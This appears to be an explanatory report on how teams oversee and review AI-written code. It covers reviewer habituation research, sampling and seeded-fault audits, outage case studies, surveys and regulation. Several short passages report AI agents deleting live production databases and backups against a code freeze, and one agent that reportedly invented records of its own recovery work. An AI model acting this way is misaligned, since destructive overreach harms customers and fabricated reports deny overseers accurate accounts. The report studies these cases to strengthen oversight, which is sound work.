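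People can object less often without checking less well. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. At the start of a session, experts called back 4.66% of women for further tests and took 74 seconds over each woman's images. By the 200th woman without a break, they called back 3.24% and took 55 seconds. They still found the same share of cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers could tell because they knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within three years. The study measured changes over hours, so it can't rule out habituation over months, but it shows why a falling objection rate needs an independent check.

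Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, then tested whether habituation shows in the wording of comments. They analysed 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers, measuring how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code and whether they asked for action. Although reviewers commented less often than before, none of the four measures declined steadily, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

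The researchers also trained models to guess whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's comments. They scored each model by combining its precision *P* (the share of its "late" guesses that were right) with its recall *R* (the share of late groups that it found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Since 55% of the groups were late, a program that always answers "late" has a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1, which give it a score of 0.71. A simple model based on the four wording measures scored 0.485, and one based on *embeddings*, which represent the meaning of text as lists of numbers, scored 0.74.

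Yu and colleagues consider the embeddings a usable signal for monitoring habituation. But a score of 0.74 is barely better than always giving the same answer, and a reviewer's comments can also change because they have moved to another part of the project. Changes in approval rates also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a team that waits for comments to get vaguer would get no early warning.

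### How definitions reverse the result

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used the pull request histories of 2,860 public projects to check whether a person had reviewed each change at all. Among merged AI-authored pull requests, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about the 14% seen in human-authored ones by early 2026. The median time to merge AI-authored pull requests rose from roughly 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

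Both findings can be true, although Agarwal's team describes this trend as the opposite of habituation. A project can start requiring a review of every change while its reviewers object less often. The studies also cover different periods. Yu's data ends in July 2025, when many projects still merged agents' work without review.

A third study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the second. It used the same public dataset as Yu's team and found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-authored pull requests, and a comment from a person on only 16%. But in projects with both AI-authored and human-written pull requests, people had taken part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-authored ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The 61% therefore seems to have more to do with which projects use agents than with how reviewers treat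 agents' code.

The studies also differ in what they count as a review. Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish a silent approval from no review, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. Yu's team counted a silent approval as an approval. If a reviewer reads a change closely, finds nothing wrong and approves it without commenting, Duma's team would count the change as unreviewed, while Yu's would count the approval as possible evidence of habituation.

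People often comment on pull requests to give the agent orders, such as "fix the failing test", which aren't reviews in the usual sense. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, such orders made up 26% of human comments on agents' work and under 2% of those on people's work. Duma's team counted them as human participation.

Researchers must also decide who wrote the code. In Agarwal's data, the only person to look at an AI-authored pull request was often the developer who had asked the agent to write it. If the agent is the author, this developer is an independent reviewer. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work. These percentages, some of them recalculated from the studies' tables, show how much depends on the choice:

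| What counts as human review | AI-authored | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review, if the agent is the author (Agarwal) | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Independent review, if the agent is a tool (Agarwal) | 25.4% | 48.0% |
| Any human comment, including orders to an agent (Duma) | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Comments per 100 pull requests, excluding orders to agents and other tools (Duma) | 43 | 74 |

Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code in the first row, but about half as much in the second. Similarly, in Duma's data, people took part about equally often for both kinds of code but wrote about 40% fewer ordinary comments on agents' work.

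The share of pull requests that go unreviewed also depends on how it is averaged. In Agarwal's data, about 14% of human-written pull requests had no human review when every pull request is weighted equally, but the figure rises to 30.5% when every project is weighted equally, because many small projects have nobody else to do a review.

Before a team calculates its own figures, it should write down what counts as a review and keep that definition fixed. For most purposes, the developer who prompted the agent should count as the author. A developer who misunderstood the task probably gave the agent the same misunderstanding and is unlikely to notice it in the result.

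Asking reviewers isn't conclusive either. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 62.5% of those who described how their reviewing had changed said they now checked AI-authored pull requests more deeply, for example by running the code or examining edge cases. They may be right, but a reviewer who has gradually stopped checking could sincerely give the same answer.

### Re-reading a sample of approvals

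A second person can re-read some of the changes that reviewers have approved. Medical laboratories check negative results this way. US rules, in a copy published by OMB.report, require them to re-examine slides from at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that staff judged negative. A negative result resembles an approval because nobody would otherwise look at it again unless the patient became ill.

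The Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed that laboratories choose cases at random but include some patients at higher risk, and that the extra slides count towards the second reader's workload limit. An engineering team could likewise choose most of its sample at random and add some changes that affect money or permissions. It also has to give the second reader time, or the second reviews will be shallow too.

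The second reader should be someone who didn't prompt the agent or work on the change. They should see the version the first reviewer approved, without that reviewer's comments. They should record only problems serious enough to have justified holding the change back, because an experienced engineer can find something to improve in almost any code.

Suppose a team approves 1,000 changes in a quarter, re-reads 100 chosen at random and finds serious problems in 4. The best estimate is that reviewers missed serious problems in 40 changes, but with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be from about 16 to 98. The second reader also misses some problems, and if they find 60% of them, the estimate rises to about 67.

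The team can combine this with the number of serious problems that reviewers caught. If they caught 60 before approval, their catch rate was about

60 / (60 + 67) ≈ 47%.

Ignoring the second reader's misses would give 60%. Both figures are still too high if the two readers share blind spots.

Re-reading 100 changes at half an hour each takes 50 hours. A smaller sample can still reveal widespread failures, such as serious problems in 10 changes out of 30. But if the team finds none in 30, up to about 10% of its approved changes could still have serious problems.

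The same method works for incident reports. Once a month, someone who wasn't involved could check one in ten approved reports to see whether the stated cause came before the first error. The ticket-booking draft named a cause that did not come before the first error.

The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends similar records for any human review of AI decisions. Its *Human review* advises organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. In code review, the reasons are useful because they show whether a reviewer found a wrong calculation or just disliked a variable name. *Human review* also recommends manageable caseloads and a way to re-review decisions in case one reviewer's judgement is poor.

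### Long streaks and reviewer rotation

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends *streak audits*, in which a second person looks at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. If a reviewer normally objects to a share *r* of changes, the probability of approving the next *n* in a row is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Twenty approvals in a row strongly suggest that a reviewer who usually objects to 30% of changes has started reviewing differently, since the probability of such a streak would otherwise be 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008. For a reviewer who usually objects to 5%, the probability is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the same streak is ordinary.

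| Usual share of objections | Chance of approving 20 in a row | Streak with less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 13 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 21 |
| 10% | 12% | 44 |
| 5% | 36% | 90 |

Among the reviews by Yu's group that gave a verdict, reviewers asked for changes in 29% of the first tenth and 12% of the last tenth. A team should set the threshold for each reviewer from that reviewer's own earlier rate, because a gradual loss of attention will look normal against a baseline of recent reviews.

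The probabilities apply to one particular run of 20 reviews, but a busy reviewer has many chances to approve 20 in a row. Over 1,000 reviews, someone who consistently objects to 30% of changes has about a one-in-five chance of doing so at least once. The formula also assumes that each decision is independent, but an agent might submit 25 nearly identical changes to remove unused code, and a careful reviewer could reasonably approve them all.

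For these reasons, a streak of approvals should prompt the team to re-read a few of the changes in it, but shouldn't count against the reviewer. Reviewers can also break a streak with a trivial objection. If a team announces that 20 approvals in a row trigger an audit, reviewers may complain about formatting on every nineteenth change to avoid one.

The researchers also propose a dashboard that shows people their own approval rates alongside later defects, and rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too much of the agents' work. They didn't test any of these. One of their results suggests that moving a reviewer from one agent to another wouldn't help much. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 percentage points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7). Reviewers might need a period away from agents' code altogether.

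When reviewers rotate, a newcomer to a part of the system may miss a problem that its regular reviewer would recognise. A team could limit rotation to people who know the code, or add an occasional outside reviewer while keeping the regular one.

If the team assigns changes at random, rotation also makes reviewers easier to compare. Suppose two people each review 100 changes from the same pool, and one objects to 25 and the other to 8. Chance alone would produce such a large gap only about once in 800 comparisons. Without random assignment, the second person might have received easier changes. Even with random assignment, the team knows only that the two apply different standards. As with the mammogram readers, the one who objects less might be raising fewer false alarms. To find out, the team has to re-read some of the changes on which the two reviewers might have disagreed.

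### Planting faults

The most direct test is to put a known error, called a *seeded fault*, in a document and see whether the reviewer finds it. Airports have long used the same method, because screeners almost never see a real bomb and otherwise get little practice or feedback. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection.

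Aviation security rules from the European Union (2023) set out how a system that tests screeners with false images should work. Screeners get no sign that a false image is coming. Only authorised people can control the system, and one administrator is responsible for its settings. After each response to a false image, the system shows the screener whether they found or missed it. It also shows a message if they raised an alarm when there was no false image. The system identifies each screener and can store their results for at least 12 months.

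Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at many airports who score below a minimum on projected images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport they studied found 88% of the projected images.

Unrealistic images can make this score misleading, because screeners could learn to spot fakes instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, and estimated that 34% contained either a visible artefact, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario. These flaws affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which airport staff missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives.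 The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a high score on planted images doesn't guarantee that people find well-hidden weapons.

Seeded faults in code should resemble errors that agents make. A missing bracket is useless because automated checks would catch it. A `retries=3` in a payment refactor is much better, since it looks sensible and passes the agent's tests. Past incidents are a good source of faults if the reviewers don't remember them.

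The planted faults should also vary in kind. In interviews for *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 37.5% of participants said they looked for different things when they thought a model had written the code. One test manager paid little attention to code labelled as AI-generated unless there was time to spare. Participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and more problems of quality or consistency. If a team plants only untidy code, these reviewers will score well and still miss a wrong calculation.

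The danger is that a reviewer approves the fault and the team ships it. A team can reduce this risk in several ways:

1. Reviewers know that the team plants faults but don't know when.
2. One administrator keeps a private list of every fault, with the exact version of the code that contains it.
3. The administrator chooses a change that isn't urgent, saves a clean copy and adds the fault with the author's agreement.
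4. The merge tool refuses any version on the list, even after approval. The team first tests this block with a harmless change.
5. As soon as the reviewer decides, a message reveals the fault, and the administrator restores the clean copy.
6. If nobody reviews the change within two days, the administrator removes the fault.

The block should act only when someone tries to merge, since an earlier warning would give the test away. The administrator must exclude changes that other developers or agents can build on before they merge, because the fault could spread into code that the block doesn't cover. If the reviewer misses the fault, a different person should review the clean version, because it may contain real problems that the first reviewer also missed.

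The administrator should ask someone else to confirm that the faulty version is wrong and the clean version is right. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that paired 12 faulty programs, all of which passed automated verification, with 12 clean ones. An expert spent about five minutes checking each pair. The audit found 10 of the 12 faults and accepted all 12 clean programs.

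A team that tests reviewers by planting faults in some changes should compare objections to those changes with objections to similar changes without planted faults. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have found every fault.

Suppose that reviewers find 18 of 30 seeded faults. Their observed catch rate is *p* = 0.6, but with only *n* = 30 faults, luck has a large effect. A common 95% range is the Wilson interval, which the audit also used:

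[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This gives (0.664 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or about 42% to 75%. In the earlier example, where 10% of submitted changes are defective and reviewers approve 98% of sound ones, about 3% to 6% of approved changes would be defective. The catch-rate estimate is precise enough to show that the reviewers aren't rubber-stamping these kinds of fault, but not to detect a modest decline. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%, the team would need nearly 100 faults before the fall and as many after it.

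Results for individuals are even less precise. If ten reviewers share the 30 faults, each sees three, and someone who finds two could have a true catch rate anywhere from 21% to 94%. Airports can score individual screeners because they project images constantly, but a software team should usually judge the group. Using so few results in performance reviews would be unfair and would give colleagues a reason to warn one another about planted faults.

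The team also has to decide whether reviewers should see an AI tool's comments during the test. The test measures what reviewers find unaided if the comments are hidden, and how well the team's actual process works if they are shown. The most useful faults to seed are the kinds the AI tool usually misses, because catching them depends on the reviewer.

Reviewers who know that some changes contain a planted fault may read everything more carefully, at least for a while. This is a benefit as long as the programme continues, and airports use false images partly for this reason. But the catch rate may then be higher during the programme than it was before, and it may not last after the team stops planting faults.

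In an incident report, the administrator could move the time of a restart by an hour or replace the cause with something that happened after the first error. Missing the change would not directly harm customers, but an AI tool might retrieve the false report during the next outage. The administrator should therefore keep the altered draft out of the archive and the task tracker, and correct it before the review meeting. If a manager signs the altered draft without opening a graph, the signature gives little assurance that the report is accurate.

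## Failures that passed review, and who answers for an approval

Since 2025, news reports have blamed several outages on AI tools and on the people who were supposed to check them. Showing that rubber-stamping caused an outage would require evidence that a machine wrote the faulty part, that a person approved it, and that a proper check could have found the fault. None of the best-known cases has evidence of all three. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, warns that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code, but says the best argument against him is that nobody can point to an outage it caused.

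### Amazon's shopping site

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that during one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter. The line was deleted before the meeting, according to the newspaper, which had seen both versions. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a rule that Amazon reportedly introduced afterwards, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on all AI-assisted changes.

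Amazon denies most of this, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code and that reports of new approval requirements are false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also specifically denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off (Fortune, 2026).

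Amazon may still have tightened its process without adopting the sign-off rule. Roytburg cites a CNBC report on a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

By Amazon's account, an engineer made an error of commission by acting on the machine's advice. Amazon didn't say who approved the engineer's action, if anyone did, or whether this was the six-hour outage. It also called the cause "unrelated to AI" on the grounds that its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far, a distinction that the newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks. Bad advice can trigger a failure that weak safeguards then make worse, so a good incident report would list both as causes.

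The Financial Times account would link AI to more of the incidents, but "AI-assisted" could describe a change that an agent wrote entirely or one where an engineer asked a chatbot a question. It is also unclear whether someone deleted the line because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. A team can avoid this ambiguity in its own incident reports by keeping every version and recording why anyone changed the stated cause.

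### Agents with too much access

About three weeks earlier, Amazon had disputed another Financial Times report. According to GeekWire, that report claimed Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, the company's cloud computing division. Amazon says the second outage never happened. The other, in December 2025, interrupted a tool that shows customers their cloud spending in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon blames a role with the wrong permissions and says the same error could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

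Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. That suggests people could previously get access without a second person's approval. If so, there was no review, which is a different failure from a reviewer approving something without reading it.

A more clear-cut case occurred in 2025 at Replit, which offers an AI coding agent. According to Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, Replit acknowledged that its agent had deleted data from a customer's live database, which Replit hadn't separated well enough from the development database. Replit restored the data, then separated the two databases by default. Woodruff adds that a code freeze was in force, so nobody should have been changing anything. He also describes an agent that deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in April 2026 with a single nine-second command.

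Neither deletion seems to have gone through a pull request, so code reviewers had no chance to reject them. Scrutiny was needed earlier, when someone gave the agent access to live data. Hall recommends withholding production credentials from development agents and requiring separate authorisation for any release that alters stored data.

These cases provide little evidence that rubber-stamping has caused major outages, but they don't show that reviewers catch everything either. Companies rarely publish who approved a faulty change or whether an agent wrote it. The interviewee who told Newman's team about an AI-written mail fix that broke something else was describing a failure of review too small to make the news.

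### Two outages without an AI culprit

In October 2025, an AWS outage disrupted services for more than 14 hours. Programs find a service by looking up its address in DNS. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly plans the DNS addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, and three copies of another program apply those plans. Before starting, each copy checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

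That night, while one copy was running unusually slowly, another applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up deleted that old plan. This left DynamoDB's address record for the region empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

This is a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. Hall points out that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code. A reviewer could easily have missed the defect, because the check's result was correct when the check ran but out of date by the time the program used it.

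The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 took down email and Teams for nearly 24 hours. The next day, Microsoft said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*).

Two days later, Microsoft's preliminary report blamed a defect in a July update to the servers that handle incoming connections. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the update passed its load tests because Microsoft ran them mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less harm. The bug stayed dormant for over three months. Then traffic from Teams moved to servers that had already lost nearly 14% of their capacity, and within two hours more than 80% of them had stopped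 responding. A load test on the newer, more powerful machines might have caught the defect, which a closer reading of the code might have missed.

Microsoft denied that AI was involved, but the same statement gave an explanation that the company soon replaced. Later reports don't contradict the denial, and Woodruff believes it despite having reason to want a different answer. But outsiders can't check how engineers wrote the July update. Without evidence of AI's role, nobody can draw conclusions about AI-written code from an outage at a company that uses AI heavily, and a company's assurance that AI wasn't involved calls for the same caution.

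The changing explanations also show that an early account can be provisional. The preliminary report attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, while the final report from Microsoft (2026), dated 20 November, calls it planned maintenance. These may be two descriptions of the same thing. There is no sign that a machine drafted any of these accounts, and Microsoft had promised a fuller report from the start. None of the cases here involves a machine-written incident report that a team approved and later found to be wrong. The closest is a case in the AI Incident Database in which a coding agent reportedly invented records of its own recovery work.

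### What the outage survey measured

An October 2026 survey suggested that such failures are common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% of the 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. They worked at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes that the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey for Undo, which works on AI-powered root cause analysis. Undo benefits if companies believe that AI-written code is hard to debug.

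The headline claims more than the leaders did. They reported incidents linked to AI tools, which could include cases like Amazon's outdated wiki, and they answered from memory instead of supplying incident records. A single incident in six months was also enough to count. For a company that has 20 incidents in that time, each with an 8% chance of having a link to AI, the chance of at least one is

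1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%.

So the survey's result could arise even if AI tools played a part in fewer than one incident in ten. If AI writes half of a company's code, it will probably be linked to many incidents even if its code is no worse than human-written code.

Other vendors' surveys give very different figures.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
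| Undo | Debugging tools | An incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months | 81% |
| Qodo | AI code review | At least one AI-related production incident | 89% |
| Qodo | AI code review | A complete outage directly caused by AI-written code | 25% |
| Aikido | Security tools | A serious incident linked to AI code | 20% |

Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* covers 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States, and Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* covers 450 developers and security staff in Europe and the United States. The surveys asked different people, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between their results. Within Qodo's survey, the share reporting an incident falls from 89% to 25% when only complete outages caused by AI-written code count.

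In *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* from New Relic, which sells monitoring software, most respondents rated AI-written code above human-written code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it shipped. The code may have looked better than it was, but a team would also see more incidents if it shipped three times as much code of the same quality.

Counting incidents per change partly solves that problem. Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which production incidents per pull request rose 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. Faros is another vendor, and larger pull requests would raise the figure even if each line were as safe as before. The company that He and colleagues studied saw no rise in the share of changes it had to undo.

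In Undo's survey, according to Stokel-Walker, 93% of the leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. The leaders could report only the errors that had been discovered, so the survey can't show how many wrong diagnoses nobody noticed.

### Putting a name on the change

Teams that worry about reviewers approving work they haven't read often adopt a rule about who is responsible. The simplest rule requires every AI-authored pull request to have a named human owner who can explain it and will fix it if it breaks. The owner has to spend time understanding code they didn't write. If the tool automatically names whoever prompted the agent, the rule has no effect, because that person can be listed as the owner without reading the code.

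A named owner can also take the blame for something they had no real chance to check. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a manager expects an engineer to own 40 machine-written changes a week, naming the engineer on each one mainly protects the manager. Owners should therefore be able to refuse a change and have enough time to read what they accept. For an incident report, the owner should be able to show the evidence for the stated cause without opening the draft.

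Requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, the rule that Amazon says it never adopted, gives the work to the people with the least time. If a team has four senior engineers and 12 others, and each of those 12 submits six AI-assisted changes a week, each senior engineer has 18 changes to approve. At 20 minutes per change, that takes six hours a week. A senior engineer who can spare only two hours has less than seven minutes for each change.

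Kaufman and Murali's experiment suggested that seniority doesn't guarantee a better check either. A senior engineer who has never worked on the payment system may know less about its retries than the junior who maintains it. Hall objects that adding approvers makes the queue longer "without making anyone better informed". Sign-off makes more sense if the team uses risk tiering to reserve it for a few dangerous changes and chooses an approver who knows that part of the system.

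### Disclosing the use of AI

A rule requiring people to disclose AI use is easy to follow and gives reviewers some warning. But once nearly every pull request carries the label, as happened at the company in He's study, it no longer helps reviewers decide what to read closely. Labelled changes there also took longer to merge, which gives authors a reason to leave the label off. And a label for AI-written code would not have applied to the Amazon incident, where, by Amazon's account, AI supplied only advice.

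It helps more to disclose what the AI did and what a person checked. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. A language model labelled the reports, and people checked the cases where a second model disagreed. The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high if AI had helped to reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high if it had helped to diagnose it. There was no such association when AI had helped to write the report. AI-involved reports tended to be more complete than others but were not necessarily more valid.

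Even useful AI help needs checking. Maintainers, the people who run a project, rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated programs meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5.1% of the others. Reviewers can verify a disclosure such as "The agent wrote the fix, and I ran the old and new versions with the provider disconnected." But people will soon tick a checkbox labelled "I have reviewed this AI-generated code" every time, because they can't submit the form without it.

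### Open-source projects' limits

Open-source projects can't rely on managers or job titles, because anyone may send them a change. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% (about 60 projects) required contributors to disclose AI use. Rahman and colleagues also cite research linking such policies to more disclosure and fuller discussion in reviews, though projects that write a policy may already be better organised.

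Restrictions mostly hurt newcomers. In earlier research that Rahman's team cites, casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. A project that turns them away loses little code at first but may lose future maintainers. In a study of 294 projects under pressure from AI-generated contributions, the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below the researchers' estimate of what it would otherwise have been.

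A ban is also hard to enforce, because maintainers usually can't prove that a machine wrote something. They have to rely on the contributor's word, so the ban mostly restricts honest contributors.

Limits can also go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after the share that proved genuine fell below 5%. By April that share had recovered to about 16%, and by October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality". Better models probably account for some of the recovery, but ending the payments also removed a reason to send in junk. A project that banned AI-written reports in January would have had good reason to reconsider by October.

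Liu's team recommends judging a report by whether others can reproduce it, whether someone verified the AI's claims, and whether a person is accountable for the submission and any follow-up. They followed this advice in 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. Maintainers accepted 37 (70%) and rejected two, with the rest undecided. Across the team's dataset, the acceptance rate was 26%. But researchers who study bug reports are unusually careful reporters, and the comparison can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of checking.

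### What auditors look for

Security auditors often ask for evidence that someone approved each change, and clicking "approve" provides it. Many software companies use an audit called SOC 2 to show customers that their security controls work. One of its criteria, CC8.1, covers whether the company authorises, tests and approves changes. The auditor typically picks a sample of changes and looks for records of these steps. The records would all exist even if a reviewer had approved all 25 changes in a sample within ten seconds of opening them.

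This is a reasonable way to find out whether people bypass the process, but it wasn't designed to measure how many defects reviewers catch. A company that wants its audit to cover that can add a stronger control, such as re-reading a random sample of approved changes every quarter, and the auditor can then test whether the company did so. Many companies will be reluctant, because once the control is in the audit documents, they have to carry it out every quarter.

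The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. If a company reviews its own software by hand before release, the reviewer must be someone other than the original author and must know how to review code for security. Management must also approve the result. The rule works only if it's clear who the author is, so a company that uses agents should state that the developer who prompted the agent counts as the author.

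### Deadlines for incident reports

European Union rules require some organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities in stages.

| Rule | Who must report | First notice | Fuller notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Providers of important services, such as energy, healthcare and cloud computing | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notice |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the fuller notice |
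| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements, for severe security incidents | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the fuller notice |

NIS2 works through national laws, which countries were supposed to have in place by October 2024. The rules for financial firms have applied since January 2025, and the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026. These rules cover only some outages. Under NIS2, for example, an incident must be significant, but an ordinary software failure can qualify if it disrupts the service badly enough.

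Tight deadlines make machine-written drafts attractive, and the risk is modest for the early notices because the organisation can correct them. A company whose understanding developed like Microsoft's would have had one explanation at 24 hours and another at 72. But the final NIS2 report must describe the likely root cause, so someone should check the order of events and find a source for every claim before it goes to a regulator.

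NIS2 also requires a company's management to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and management can be held liable for breaches. An engineer's approval of a pull request doesn't transfer that duty to the engineer.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions to mention automation bias by name. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop the system.

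The article doesn't cover code review in general. The Act's high-risk category includes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and an AI coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes software. If a team uses an agent to build a program that ranks job applicants, Article 14 concerns the recruiter who oversees the rankings, not the engineer who reviews the pull requests. The Act could affect code review indirectly, because the high-risk category also includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. It might cover a tool that uses AI to score how attentively each reviewer works.

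Even where the article applies, awareness of the bias is a weak safeguard, since teaching Skitka's students about it helped only partly. For one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act goes further and requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement to confirm separately is worth copying in code review, where the second approver can usually see that the first has already approved.

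The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that builds or uses a high-risk system should take its deadline from the amended text of the Act, because many older compliance guides still give the August 2026 date.
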